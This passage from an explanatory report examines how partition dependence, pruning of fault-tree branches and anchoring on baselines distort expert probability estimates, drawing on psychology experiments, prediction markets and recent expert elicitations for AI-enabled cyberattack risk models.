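Fox and Rottenstreich tested whether wordings like "the hottest day will be" simply make events seem less likely. They asked 42 people whether the warmest day of the week would fall on a weekday or at the weekend. Equal shares give the weekdays a probability of 1/2 if people count two options, and 5/7 if they count seven days. As the equal-shares explanation predicts, the average probability people gave to a weekday was higher with the seven-day wording, at 72 percent compared with 61 percent.

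In another study, the 73 participants had some relevant knowledge. They read that a company would offer jobs to 10 of its 100 applicants, and they read a letter describing one applicant, K.T., as cheerful, bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. Their median estimate of K.T.'s chance of an offer was 40 percent with the two-way wording and 23 percent with the wording that suggested a comparison with the other applicants.

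In the last study, people made a choice instead of giving probabilities. They could take $10 for certain, or receive $50 if General Motors had the biggest rise of the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones index. Of those who saw the two-way wording, 23 percent took the bet, compared with 11 percent of those who saw the other wording. With 144 people, this difference was only just statistically significant on a one-tailed test.

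### The 2025 replication

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated these four studies with 603 Americans recruited online. Reviewers had approved the plan before the data came in. Each person got either the two-way or the many-way wording throughout and answered all the questions in random order. Ding and Feldman replaced General Motors, which had left the index, with IBM, and replaced a lacrosse team that no longer played in the league with the University of Michigan. They also told participants that the league had seven teams.

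The table shows the results for the five probability questions, with the two-way wording first in each pair. The effect sizes are the differences between the groups in standard deviations. For 2003, Ding and Feldman could calculate only one effect size, for the first three questions together. The last column gives w from the linear formula. If p and w are the same in both groups, w equals the difference between the average answers divided by the difference between the equal shares.

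| Event | Equal shares | Average answers in 2025 | Effect in 2003 | Effect in 2025 | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% and 14% | 31.9% and 26.7% | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Michigan wins the scoring title | 50% and 14% | 27.7% and 25.1% | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| IBM's stock rises the most | 50% and 3% | 19.8% and 18.0% | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50% and 71% | 56.8% and 66.9% | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
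| K.T. gets a job offer | 50% and 10% | 59.9% and 47.5% | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

The hottest-day result appeared again, but the effect was less than half as large as before. The lacrosse result was weaker still. A test comparing the ranks of the answers found a difference between the wordings, but a test comparing the averages did not. Together, the two weather questions are good evidence for equal shares, because the seven-day wording lowered the answer about Sunday and raised the answer about weekdays.

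Neither test showed a difference for IBM. Among people who saw this question first, the averages were further apart, at 21.9 and 13.9 percent, and the ranking test did show a difference. Among everyone else, there was almost no difference. Ding and Feldman concluded that question order probably mattered very little.

The question about K.T. was the only one where the effect was about as large as in 2003. It was also the only one that gave people information about the particular case, so having such information did not prevent the effect. The two groups' median estimates, 70 and 50 percent, were both far above the 10 percent of applicants who would get an offer. Judging by that figure alone, the many-way wording brought people closer to a sensible answer but left most of the error.

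The effect of wording on the choice between $10 and a possible $50 did not replicate. In the 2025 replication, 21 percent took the bet with the two-way wording and 24 percent with the other wording. This difference was opposite to the predicted direction and could easily be due to chance. The original study paid some participants according to their choices, while the replication paid everyone a fixed amount. In a report published with *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025), a reviewer suggested that choices may work differently from stated probabilities.

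Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful. They decided in advance that three successful studies out of four would be enough, but chose how to count the first study, in which two of three questions showed the effect, only after seeing the results. They also asked everyone to judge the probability that each event would not happen, which the original weekday and job studies had not done. Thinking about both sides may have reduced the effect of the wording. The answers about events not happening showed the same pattern, and the two probabilities for each event generally added up to 100 percent, except for IBM with the many-way wording, where the average total was 93.5 percent.

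The wording of a question only suggests a partition, so a low implied weight w in the table may mean that the wording failed to change the partition people had in mind, rather than that equal shares had little influence on them. Of the people who read the two-way question about Sunday, 34 percent still answered within five percentage points of 1/7, compared with 48 percent of those who read the other version. Many of the first group had presumably thought of the seven days anyway. People are less likely to use a different partition when a risk model prints its branches on the page.

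### Knowledge and confidence

Fox and Clemen found partition dependence in five studies, both for separate events and for quantities on a continuous scale. In two of the studies, it was weaker among people who knew more about the subject. The last study found it among leading experts in decision analysis, the field that develops methods for eliciting probabilities, so training in probability is evidently not enough to remove the effect.

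In *Between Ignorance and Truth* (2006), Kelly See, Fox and Rottenstreich controlled what participants knew by showing them a series of objects, such as coloured shapes, in which some features appeared more often than others. Participants then judged how likely each feature was. Their answers fell between the frequency they had seen and an equal share for each value the feature could take. If an object can have one of two shapes and one of four colours, the equal shares are 50 percent for each shape and 25 percent for each colour, so participants could give a shape a higher probability than a colour that had appeared equally often. Because the researchers knew the true frequencies, they could show that the pull toward equal shares makes answers inaccurate as well as inconsistent.

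People who were more confident in what they had learned showed less of a pull toward equal shares, but when the experiment made the equal shares especially obvious, the pull was strong regardless of confidence. For the pull to occur, the partition had to be obvious only when people gave their probabilities, not while they were learning. The branches on a form could therefore distort an expert's answer even if the expert had studied the subject for years without thinking in terms of any particular set of branches.

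Grouping also seems to affect how people spend and choose, though this evidence is less settled. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found that people spread money or consumption across whatever groups the options came in, and that experience or strong preferences weakened this tendency. In one of their experiments, people chose sweets from bowls that grouped the types differently. Ding and Feldman report that one later team found no such effect of grouping, but that their own laboratory replicated the research.

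AI experts may know a lot about the systems involved, and that knowledge could reduce the pull toward equal shares, as it did for Fox and Clemen's participants. It would be risky to assume that their confidence also reduces it, because the confident people in the frequency experiments had seen the events they were judging.

### Probability ranges

An expert who is unsure may prefer to give a range, such as 5 to 15 percent, but this need not remove the effect. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* (2009) reports two studies in which people without special training gave lower and upper probabilities, and their ranges also depended on the partition.

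The linear formula shows how misleading this pull could be. If w is 0.3 and the pull acts on both ends of the range, 5 to 15 percent becomes 18.5 to 25.5 percent when the event is one branch of two, and 9.5 to 16.5 percent when it is one of five. The two new ranges do not overlap, and both are narrower than the original. An analyst who saw only one of them could not tell from it that the number of branches had moved the estimate.

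Ranges did have one advantage in the studies. When the wording suggested a partition that conflicted with the correct one, some people widened their ranges to cover both. For the question about Sunday, someone might answer "14 to 50 percent", which at least shows the analyst that the person has two ways of dividing up the week in mind.

### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price can serve as a probability. Traders lose money if they get the probability wrong, and better-informed traders can correct a bad price. In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (2013), Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues looked for partition dependence in such markets.

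In a laboratory experiment, 192 people traded contracts on finance, sports and the weather. The researchers divided the possible values of each quantity into four intervals. They merged the two lowest intervals for one group of traders and the two highest for another. The Journalist's Resource, which summarises research for reporters, gives the prices for the temperature in Münster. A contract for 20 to 23.9 degrees Celsius traded at 0.354 and one for higher temperatures at 0.496, for a total of 0.850. The single contract covering both ranges traded at only 0.707.

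On average, two separate contracts cost more than the merged one by 0.267 for finance, 0.229 for sports and 0.149 for weather. Each group had three contracts, so equal shares would give one third to the merged interval and two thirds to the same interval when it is split in two. If the prices followed the linear formula, w would be about 0.80 for finance, 0.69 for sports and 0.45 for weather. These weights are much higher than those in the 2025 replication. Some of the difference may arise because the market displayed its intervals, while the replication only implied a partition. Market prices also need not add up to exactly 1, so ordinary subadditivity could account for part of the gap.

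In the laboratory markets, finance produced the largest effect of the three subjects. The failure of the IBM question is therefore more likely due to that particular question than to finance in general. Ding and Feldman suggest instead that partition dependence may not apply so well to financial judgments, since both of their unsuccessful tests involved stocks.

A second experiment, with 456 participants, ran for several weeks during the 2006 basketball playoffs and football World Cup. According to Caltech, some participants could bet on the Miami Heat winning 4 to 7 games or 8 to 11 games, while others had a single interval of 4 to 11. The participants' probabilities for the separate intervals added up to more than their probabilities for the merged intervals, by a median of 0.20 for basketball and 0.15 for football.

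In both experiments, the groups traded separately, so nobody could buy the cheap merged contract in one market and sell the two expensive ones in the other. That trade would normally bring the prices together. The results show that competition among traders who all see the same partition does not remove its influence, but the experiments did not test whether the effect would survive if traders could bet on both partitions at once.

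Sonnemann and colleagues also examined real markets, where they could not assign the partitions. Prices in 153 markets on economic statistics, run by Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs, predicted the statistics adequately but were too close to equal across the intervals. In records of 6.3 million starts by racehorses, bettors overestimated horses with little chance of winning, and did so more in races with fewer horses. An equal share is 20 percent in a race with 5 horses and 9 percent in a race with 11, so the upward pull should be stronger in the smaller race. This evidence is weaker than the experiments because horses and races differ in many other ways. Sonnemann and colleagues accept that another explanation might account for any one of their four sets of results, but argue that no single alternative accounts for all four.

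### How partition dependence differs from unpacking

The basketball result looks like the unpacking effects that support theory explains. In Caltech's report, Camerer explained the result by saying, "Whatever we're thinking about, seems more likely." Splitting 4 to 11 wins into two intervals could draw people's attention to each part, or it could lead them to give those outcomes two equal shares of probability instead of one. Either would raise the total probability they give to 4 to 11 wins.

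The two explanations disagree about events that people already think are likely. Suppose an expert believes that an attack has a 90 percent chance, and the form has two branches. With w at 0.3, the linear formula gives 78 percent, because the equal share is lower than the expert's belief. Under support theory, suppose the attack has a support of 9 and the alternative has a support of 1, which the expert halves. The judged probability is then 9/9.5, or about 95 percent. Equal shares can pull a named event's probability down or up, while discounting the alternative can only raise it. The near-equal prices in the economic markets fit the equal-shares explanation better, because attention to every interval would not by itself bring the prices of likely and unlikely intervals closer together.

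The pull toward equal shares also explains why so many people answered exactly 1/7 or 5/7 to the weather questions. Support theory can account for a lower answer about Sunday if the seven-day wording makes people think harder about the other six days, but it doesn't explain why answers cluster at those fractions. Fox and Clemen tested several older explanations of why dividing a list differently changes the probabilities people give, including that named events come to mind more easily and that people interpret vague categories differently. None fully explained their results.

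The pull toward equal shares cannot explain some findings from research on unpacking. In the linear formula, the probabilities for a complete partition always add up to 1, because the equal shares and the expert's own beliefs each add up to 1. Partition dependence therefore cannot explain why the search planners' answers for a single search area totalled more than 100 percent. It also cannot explain why naming horses lowered people's answers about Sarah and her pets. If people treated horses as an extra branch of the event, the event's equal share would rise, and so should their answers.

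Both effects can operate on the same form. An expert who judges four methods of attack one at a time may discount the alternatives to each, and may also start each judgment from one fifth. Scaling the answers so that all five branches add up to 100 percent removes the excess total but not the pull toward equal shares. The expert with a 10 percent belief in a major attack and a w of 0.3 gives the four methods a combined 31 percent and "no major attack" 69 percent. Those answers already add up to 100 percent, so scaling doesn't change them.

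## The branch for everything else

Analysts usually end a list of branches with a residual branch, labelled "other" or "all remaining causes", so that the list covers every possibility. The probability of this branch should depend on what else is on the list. If an analyst deletes ransomware from a list of attack methods, all of ransomware's probability should move to "any other method", because the deletion does not make ransomware attacks less likely. In experiments, people move only some of it there and give the rest to the branches still on the list. Psychologists call this pruning bias.

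### The car that won't start

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated the bias in 1978 with a fault tree for a car that fails to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment. College students saw a tree with six named causes and a branch for "all other problems". They estimated how many of every 100 delays caused by starting failure were due to each branch, and their answers had to add up to 100. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the named causes probably did not cover all the possibilities.

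Other students saw one of two pruned trees, each with three of the named causes missing. These were the average answers:

| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | First pruned tree (29 people) | Second pruned tree (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown | 34.3% |
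| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |

People who saw the full tree gave a total of 39 percent to the three causes missing from the first pruned tree. "All other problems" should therefore have risen from 7.8 to 46.8 percent on that pruned tree, but it rose only to 14.0. On the second pruned tree it should have risen to 61.1 percent, but it reached only 22.7.

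These answers are close to what people would have given if they had not thought of the missing causes at all. The remaining branches would then have kept their proportions and grown to fill 100 percent. On the first pruned tree, this would give 43.2 percent for the battery and 12.8 percent for "all other problems", almost exactly the students' answers. On the second, it would give 16.7 percent for "all other problems", so those students seem to have remembered a little more of what was missing. The second tree left out the battery and the fuel system, and people may remember flat batteries and empty tanks more easily than other causes.

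The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The 13 who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" 6.0 percent. The 16 who saw the first pruned tree should have given it 44.1 percent, but gave it 21.5. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41 percent of the missing probability to that branch, compared with about 16 percent for students who saw the same tree. With so few mechanics, though, the difference could be chance.

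All these comparisons use the full tree as the standard, which may be wrong too. The original paper, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), also reports that people considered a cause more important when it appeared as two branches, and that adding detail without splitting branches had only small effects. Someone who keeps splitting the named causes could therefore push the residual branch below its proper share.

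In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave starting failures a lower overall probability than people who saw the full tree. Pruning therefore changed people's estimate of the total as well as how they divided it.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that people forget causes the tree does not name. Psychologists call this an availability effect, where availability means how easily something comes to mind.

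Ambiguous labels are another possible explanation. A corroded battery cable could count as a battery problem or a starting problem. Someone who would put it under the starting system might put it under the battery if the tree left out the starting-system branch. The battery's share would then rise even if people made no mistake about how often cables corrode.

People may also trust the tree to include every major cause. The instructions in the car experiment called the named causes "major deficiencies", so a student could reasonably have assumed that any missing cause was minor. If this credibility explanation were right, the students' answers would be a sensible response to a misleading question.

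Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo emphasized forgetting in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (1988). Russo and Kolzow tested all three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994). They varied the credibility of the story behind the tree. To separate forgetting from ambiguity, they also had people generate causes of the fault and sort causes into categories as separate tasks. Forgetting was a broad threat to the accuracy of the estimates, and ambiguity added to the problem wherever a tree's designers could not remove it. Credibility explained none of the bias, although people had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree should look like.

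The fourth explanation is the pull toward equal shares. The full tree has seven branches, and four of them are either missing from the first pruned tree or labelled "all other problems". Equal shares would give these four a combined 57 percent. On the pruned tree, one branch of four covers the same causes, so its equal share is 25 percent. Pruning lowers the equal share by 32 percentage points, and the pull should lower people's answers too.

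The students' answers fell by even more than that, by 33 points on the first pruned tree and 38 on the second. The linear formula would need a weight w of 1.02 for the first tree and 1.19 for the second to produce these drops. Since w cannot exceed 1, equal shares cannot fully explain the students' answers. For the mechanics, the formula gives a weight of 0.70, which is high but possible.

Forgetting cannot be the whole explanation either, since neither it nor participants' guesses about what the researcher wanted fully accounted for Fox and Clemen's results. Forgetting and equal shares both remain as explanations, and ambiguity contributes when the labels are vague, while credibility has the least support.

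*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) reports that asking people to list causes of failure before they judge the residual branch, so that they forget fewer, can backfire. People who listed only a few causes gave "all other problems" a higher share than people who listed more. Producing a long list felt difficult, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that other causes were rare.

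Other experiments in the same paper suggest that this mainly affects people who know little about the subject. Those who knew more relied on the causes they recalled instead of how hard it was to recall them. They were also more accurate at judging a pruned tree, though they still gave the residual branch too little probability. An analyst could therefore expect a request for ten more attack methods to work better with security specialists than with a general panel.

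### Diagnoses missing from a doctor's list

Doctors face a similar problem when they consider a few likely diagnoses and group the rest together. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a 22-year-old actress with abdominal pain to 59 junior doctors at Stanford. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The researchers told everyone that the patient had only one condition and that the probabilities should add up to 100 percent.

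"None of the above" received 50 percent on average with the short list, while the same possibilities received a combined 69 percent with the long list. The probability of gastroenteritis fell from 31 to 16 percent, although the doctors had learned nothing new about the patient. The averages imply that the probability of ectopic pregnancy fell by only about 4 points. Under the linear formula, both named diagnoses should have lost the same amount, so the difference is another sign that equal shares were not the only influence.

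Appendicitis is a familiar cause of this kind of pain, so the doctors with the short list may have thought of it and still given it too little weight. A second experiment makes it clearer that forgetting is not essential. Redelmeier and colleagues told 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man with a heart attack. Each physician judged one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average judged probability |
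|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

The answers total 164 percent. The physicians judging each period could hardly have forgotten that the patient might die sooner or live longer, but they gave those possibilities too little weight. All four averages were also higher than the frequencies in the medical literature, so the answers were inaccurate as well as inconsistent.

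When there was only one alternative, the excess disappeared. In a group of 149 medical students, half judged the probability that the same patient would survive his hospital stay, and the other half judged the probability that he would die. The average answers were 78 and 21 percent, which add up to 99 percent. This supports Brenner and Koehler's argument that people do not simply favour whatever the question names.

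In the last experiment, 148 medical students decided whether to recommend a brain scan for a woman with a fever and headache who was taking steroids for lupus. The case description said that many diagnoses were possible. Of the students whose version named only sinusitis as an example, 20 percent recommended the scan, compared with 32 percent when it also named four more serious conditions. The students did not have to give any probabilities, so a list can affect people's decisions even when they don't estimate any.

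### How an incomplete list affects estimates of AI risk

The effect of an incomplete list on an AI risk model depends on how the analyst obtains the total probability. If the total is already fixed and experts only divide it among pathways, as in the car experiment, omitting pathways doesn't change the total but does distort priorities. Experts give the named pathways probability that belongs to the missing ones, so defences against the named pathways look more valuable than they are.

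If the analyst adds up the pathways to get the total probability, an incomplete list can make the total too low. Suppose the true probabilities of a major cyberattack this year are 1.0 percent by ransomware, 0.8 by sabotage, 0.6 by a poisoned update, 0.4 by bank theft and 0.2 by any other route. These add up to 3.0 percent if the analyst counts only the first pathway to cross the threshold. A model that lists only ransomware and sabotage gives 1.8 percent. A residual branch should add the missing 1.2 points, but an expert who forgets about poisoned updates and bank theft will give it 0.2 percent, for a total of 2.0 percent.

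The analyst might instead ask the expert what share of all major attacks the listed pathways cover, and divide their total by that share. In this example the correct share is 60 percent, and 1.8 divided by 0.60 gives the right answer of 3.0. But the students who saw the first pruned tree thought its three named causes covered 86 percent of starting failures, while the figure from the full tree was about 53 percent. An expert who overestimated coverage by that much would multiply the total by 1.16 instead of about 1.9.

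A residual branch can also get too much probability. Forgetting always lowers its probability, but the pull toward equal shares raises it whenever the remaining causes should get less than an equal share. Suppose a list has three well-chosen pathways and a residual branch, and the expert believes that only 1 percent of major attacks would come by a route outside those three. With w at 0.3, the linear formula gives the residual branch 8.2 percent.

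The distortion can be worse when the expert judges the residual branch as a separate yes-or-no question. The log-odds formula then turns a belief of 0.1 percent into 0.8 percent, as it did on the earlier form with two branches. Adding the 1.8 percent for the named pathways would bring the total to 2.6 percent instead of 1.9 percent.

Vague labels can also inflate the total. An AI-written program that encrypts hospital files and then shuts down the power grid could count as ransomware or sabotage. If neither label seems quite right, an expert might count it again under "any other route" after allowing for it in the named pathways.

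The probability given to a residual branch is more likely to be too low if the list of pathways leaves out important ones, and too high if the list is nearly complete. An analyst therefore cannot assume that it is too low just because people tend to neglect such branches. For AI catastrophes, nobody knows how complete the list is.

### The completeness problem

Nuclear engineers have long faced the same difficulty, which they call the completeness problem. Analysts cannot prove that a fault tree includes every way a reactor could fail, and a missing branch may matter more than all the others. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together.

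Suppose each of the five cooling systems has a 1 percent chance of being unavailable when needed. If they fail independently, the probability that all five are unavailable is 0.01 to the fifth power, or one in ten billion. But if a fire that disables all five has a probability of one in 10,000, the true risk is about a million times higher. An analyst who left out the fire could study each system carefully and still get the wrong answer.

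Records of past failures can sometimes reveal that a fault tree is missing a branch. According to Slovic and colleagues, about 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir first filled. That figure includes failures from causes that no engineer had listed. If a fault tree for an ordinary new dam gives a probability of 1 in 100,000, the engineers should suspect a missing branch or find a good reason why their dam is so much safer. Analysts have no comparable record of AI catastrophes to check their models against.

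AI also makes the list harder to complete. Traditional risk assessment assumes that analysts can identify most failure modes in advance. Jackson and colleagues argue that this assumption holds for nuclear plants and spacecraft, whose parts and operating conditions are well understood, but not for general-purpose AI systems, which people use in many settings.

### How AI risk models handle unforeseen risks

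Many AI risk modellers deal with the problem by covering only part of the risk. Touzet and colleagues found that published scenarios tend to focus on one area, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and usually don't cover the whole chain from hazard to harm. Carlsmith's six premises also leave out some routes to catastrophe. Developers increasingly write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, but Touzet and colleagues point out that these are not meant to cover every scenario either.

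Experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound is still useful for finding the largest known pathways or comparing defences. It is much less useful to a regulator deciding whether a system is below a risk limit, because a low total could mean either that the system is safe or that the list of scenarios is short. Jackson and colleagues add that nobody has an objective test for when a set of scenarios is sufficient, even in cybersecurity, where analysts have well-developed catalogues of attack methods.

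Some modellers try to make the list more systematic. Murray and colleagues sort cyberattacks by who attacks, what they target and how they do it, and choose representative scenarios from the combinations. This makes it easier to notice an empty combination. But adding up the risks of a few representative scenarios does not give the total risk unless the modeller also estimates how much of the remaining risk each one stands for.

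Jackson and colleagues describe another approach, by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues. Assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect, instead of beginning with familiar scenarios. They trace possible harms forward from the system, and backward from each harm to whatever would make it possible. They then place each risk in a broad band instead of giving it an exact probability. This search should prompt assessors to consider areas they might otherwise forget, but it can still miss a kind of harm that fits none of the categories.

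Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models with different assumptions and comparing or averaging their results. Comparing them may reveal a pathway that one model includes and another leaves out. Averaging the two totals would restore only half of the missing probability, so the modellers would do better to add the pathway to the model that lacks it. Neither comparing nor averaging helps with a pathway that is missing from every model.

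## Baselines, default values and question formats as anchors

Even if a risk model lists every pathway, the numbers on the form can still distort the experts' answers. A form might show how often attackers succeed today, give a few example probabilities, or have a slider already set to 50 percent. Any of these can act as an anchor, a number or starting point that pulls a person's estimate toward itself. An equal share for each branch is also an anchor, even if the form doesn't show it.

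### The wheel of fortune

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known anchoring experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Participants watched a wheel of fortune that the researchers had secretly rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of United Nations members, and then estimated the actual percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among people who saw 65.

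The linear formula for equal shares also works here, with the anchor in place of the equal share and a as its weight:

Estimate = a × anchor + (1 − a) × the estimate the person would give without the anchor

The anchors were 55 points apart and the estimates 20 points apart, so a is 20/55, or about 0.36. If the formula holds for both groups, people would have said about 34 percent without the wheel.

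Anchors also affect specialists. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had German legal professionals read a shoplifting case and roll a pair of dice loaded to total either 3 or 9. The professionals said whether the sentence should be higher or lower than that number of months, and then chose a sentence. The average sentence was about 5 months after a 3 and about 8 months after a 9.

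### Baselines that deserve some weight

The numbers from the wheel and the dice carried no information, so any shift in people's estimates toward them was an error. But an expert judging how often attackers succeed with AI should use the risk model's baseline if it is a sound estimate of how often they succeed without AI.

An expert's answer does not show whether the baseline influenced it by the right amount. Suppose a form gives a baseline of 25 percent, and two experts both answer that attackers with AI would succeed 35 percent of the time. One has good reason to accept the baseline and thinks that AI adds 10 points. The other knows a lot about such attacks and would have said 60 percent without seeing the baseline, but seeing it lowered the answer to 35. For the second expert, a in the formula is about 0.71.

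Giving another group a different baseline only partly solves the problem. Experts who trust a baseline of 40 percent and think that AI adds 10 points should answer 50, so a rise in the average answer to 50 isn't necessarily an error. To measure the error, researchers need to know how far the answers should move. They can use a number that everyone knows is uninformative, as Tversky and Kahneman did, but people may treat a credible baseline differently.

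### The 2025 malware workshop

Several current models of AI misuse start from a baseline, and experts estimate how far AI would raise it. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this for one step of an attack in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. In their scenario, a cybercrime group uses targeted phishing emails to get into a large company's systems, installs malware, and steals data or money. The experts judged only whether the group would succeed in creating and deploying the malware, assuming that the phishing had worked and that the group had full access to an AI model.

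The researchers told the experts that the group would succeed 25 percent of the time without AI, an estimate that professional forecasters had made for another study. The experts then considered five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles for testing AI models. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if that task was the hardest its AI model could solve. They had fifteen minutes per task to answer alone, discuss the answers in one of two discussion groups, and revise their own.

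The table gives the average of the final answers in each group. It ranks the tasks by how long the fastest human team took to solve them.

| Hardest task the AI can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28.3% | 27.0% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 41.5% | 27.7% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39.0% | 30.0% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58.3% | 33.0% |
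| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 71.7% | 38.0% |

These averages come from very few people. Seven experts answered for the two easiest tasks, but only five for the others (three in group A and two in group B). The researchers excluded two more who had misunderstood the question.

Murray and colleagues concluded that the AI models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, would raise the group's chance of success from 25 percent to 30–35 percent, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65 percent. AI models soon got much better at these tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, solved about 20 percent of Cybench's tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 60 percent later that year.

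The experts clearly worked from the baseline of 25 percent. None of the published answers is below it, and the first answers include 25.1 and 25.5 percent, which hardly anyone would choose without having seen that number. Staying at or above the baseline may be reasonable, since criminals can ignore an AI model that doesn't help them.

It is harder to say whether the baseline lowered the answers. Group B gave 38 percent for the hardest task, which is what the formula predicts for people who would otherwise have agreed with group A's 72 percent but gave the baseline a weight of 0.72. But group B also made a good argument for a low figure, which was that real malware development involves many messy, connected problems, so an AI model that solves isolated puzzles would help only a little. Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited skills and would gain a lot from such a model.

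The order of the tasks may also have acted as an anchor. The experts saw them in order of difficulty, and some said afterwards that they had felt inclined to raise the probability each time. Even so, two of the five who finished gave a lower probability for Unbreakable than for the easier Network Tools. One of them explained that Unbreakable was more tedious than creative. Strictly speaking, neither should have lowered the probability, because the experts were supposed to assume that a model able to solve the harder task could also solve the easier one.

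Colleagues' answers may also have acted as anchors. One member of group B first gave 75 percent for the easiest task, while the other two gave 25 and 25.5 percent. After the discussion, that person changed the answer to 30 percent. The change could have been a correction, since some people had misread the question at first. The two members of group B who stayed to the end gave the same final answer as each other on each of the last three tasks.

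### Nine models built on baselines

In their nine later models of cyberattack, Murray and colleagues applied the same approach to whole attacks. Each model calculates the expected harm per year from four factors:

Expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities for its steps, such as getting into a network and running code there. The researchers set a baseline for each factor using records of past attacks, published statistics and expert review. They then obtained estimates of each factor for AI models that could solve increasingly difficult tasks.

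Anchoring would compound across the four factors. If AI doubles each one, expected harm becomes 16 times as large. But if experts move only halfway from each baseline to the correct value, they multiply each factor by 1.5, and the model's estimate of harm would be only about 5 times as large as the baseline.

If the baseline for damage is twice the true figure but the experts raise it by the right proportion, the model's estimate of how many times AI multiplies the harm will be correct, but its estimate of the harm in dollars will be twice as high as it should be. An error in the baseline would therefore matter more to a regulator comparing the total with a dollar limit than to a security team comparing the effects of AI on different attacks.

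To save the experts' time, the researchers did not ask how AI would change any baseline probability of 85 percent or more, and used those baselines as final values in the models. Each of these probabilities has little room to rise, but increases in several of them can matter together. If AI raised the probability of each of three steps from 85 to 95 percent, the probability of completing all three would rise by about 40 percent.

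Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. In each round, every expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability, giving a range and written reasons for each of the fifty estimates.

One of these experts gave a figure for one factor that was only a third of the baseline. Murray and colleagues suggest that this expert may have ignored the baseline. The expert may instead have thought the baseline was much too high, in which case it did not strongly anchor that answer. Another expert gave the same figure at all five levels of AI ability for one factor. The first answer may have anchored the other four, or the expert may have thought AI made no difference to that factor.

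For the other eight risk models, the researchers used language models as simulated cybersecurity experts. In their published instructions, they made the baseline prominent by telling the language model to consider it when setting a plausible range, and later to check both the ratio and the difference between its estimate and the baseline.

The language models still did not always preserve the baseline. In two of the eight risk models, expected harm fell when attackers used the best AI of the time. One reason was that the language models predicted that AI tools would mislead attackers or slow them down. Another was that their ranges were often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's.

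The range matters because the models calculate the average of an unbounded quantity, such as damage, from its minimum, best guess and maximum:

Average = (minimum + 4 × best guess + maximum) / 6

Suppose the baseline damage has a minimum of $10,000, a best guess of $20,000 and a maximum of $200,000. The average is about $48,000. If a language model lowers only the maximum, to $40,000, the average falls to about $22,000, and expected harm falls by more than half.

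### A test with falsified baselines

In a small test of their review process, Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve baseline probabilities for an attack without AI and rewrote the reasons to match. They then asked a cybersecurity expert to check all twelve, warning that the scenario might contain false values.

| Step of the attack | Original | Falsified | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
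| Running code on the victim's computers | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting the victim's data | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

The reviewer objected to all three, and the researchers concluded that the process works, at least for cyberattacks. It is encouraging that the reviewer did not simply accept the false figures, but the test cannot measure anchoring because nobody reviewed the same steps with the original figures. The reviewer gave 60 percent for running code, which is closer to the original 50 than to the false 85. The false baseline had a weight of about 0.29 if the reviewer would have said 50 without seeing any figure, and no weight if the reviewer would have said 60 anyway. The warning may also have made the reviewer more suspicious than usual.

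In their report on the nine models, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that showing reviewers a finished model may bias them toward its figures. They suggest having several experts build models independently and then work toward a consensus, though this would cost more.

None of these studies gave different baselines to comparable groups of experts, so the size of the anchoring effect in models of AI misuse is unknown.

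### Percentages and "1 in X"

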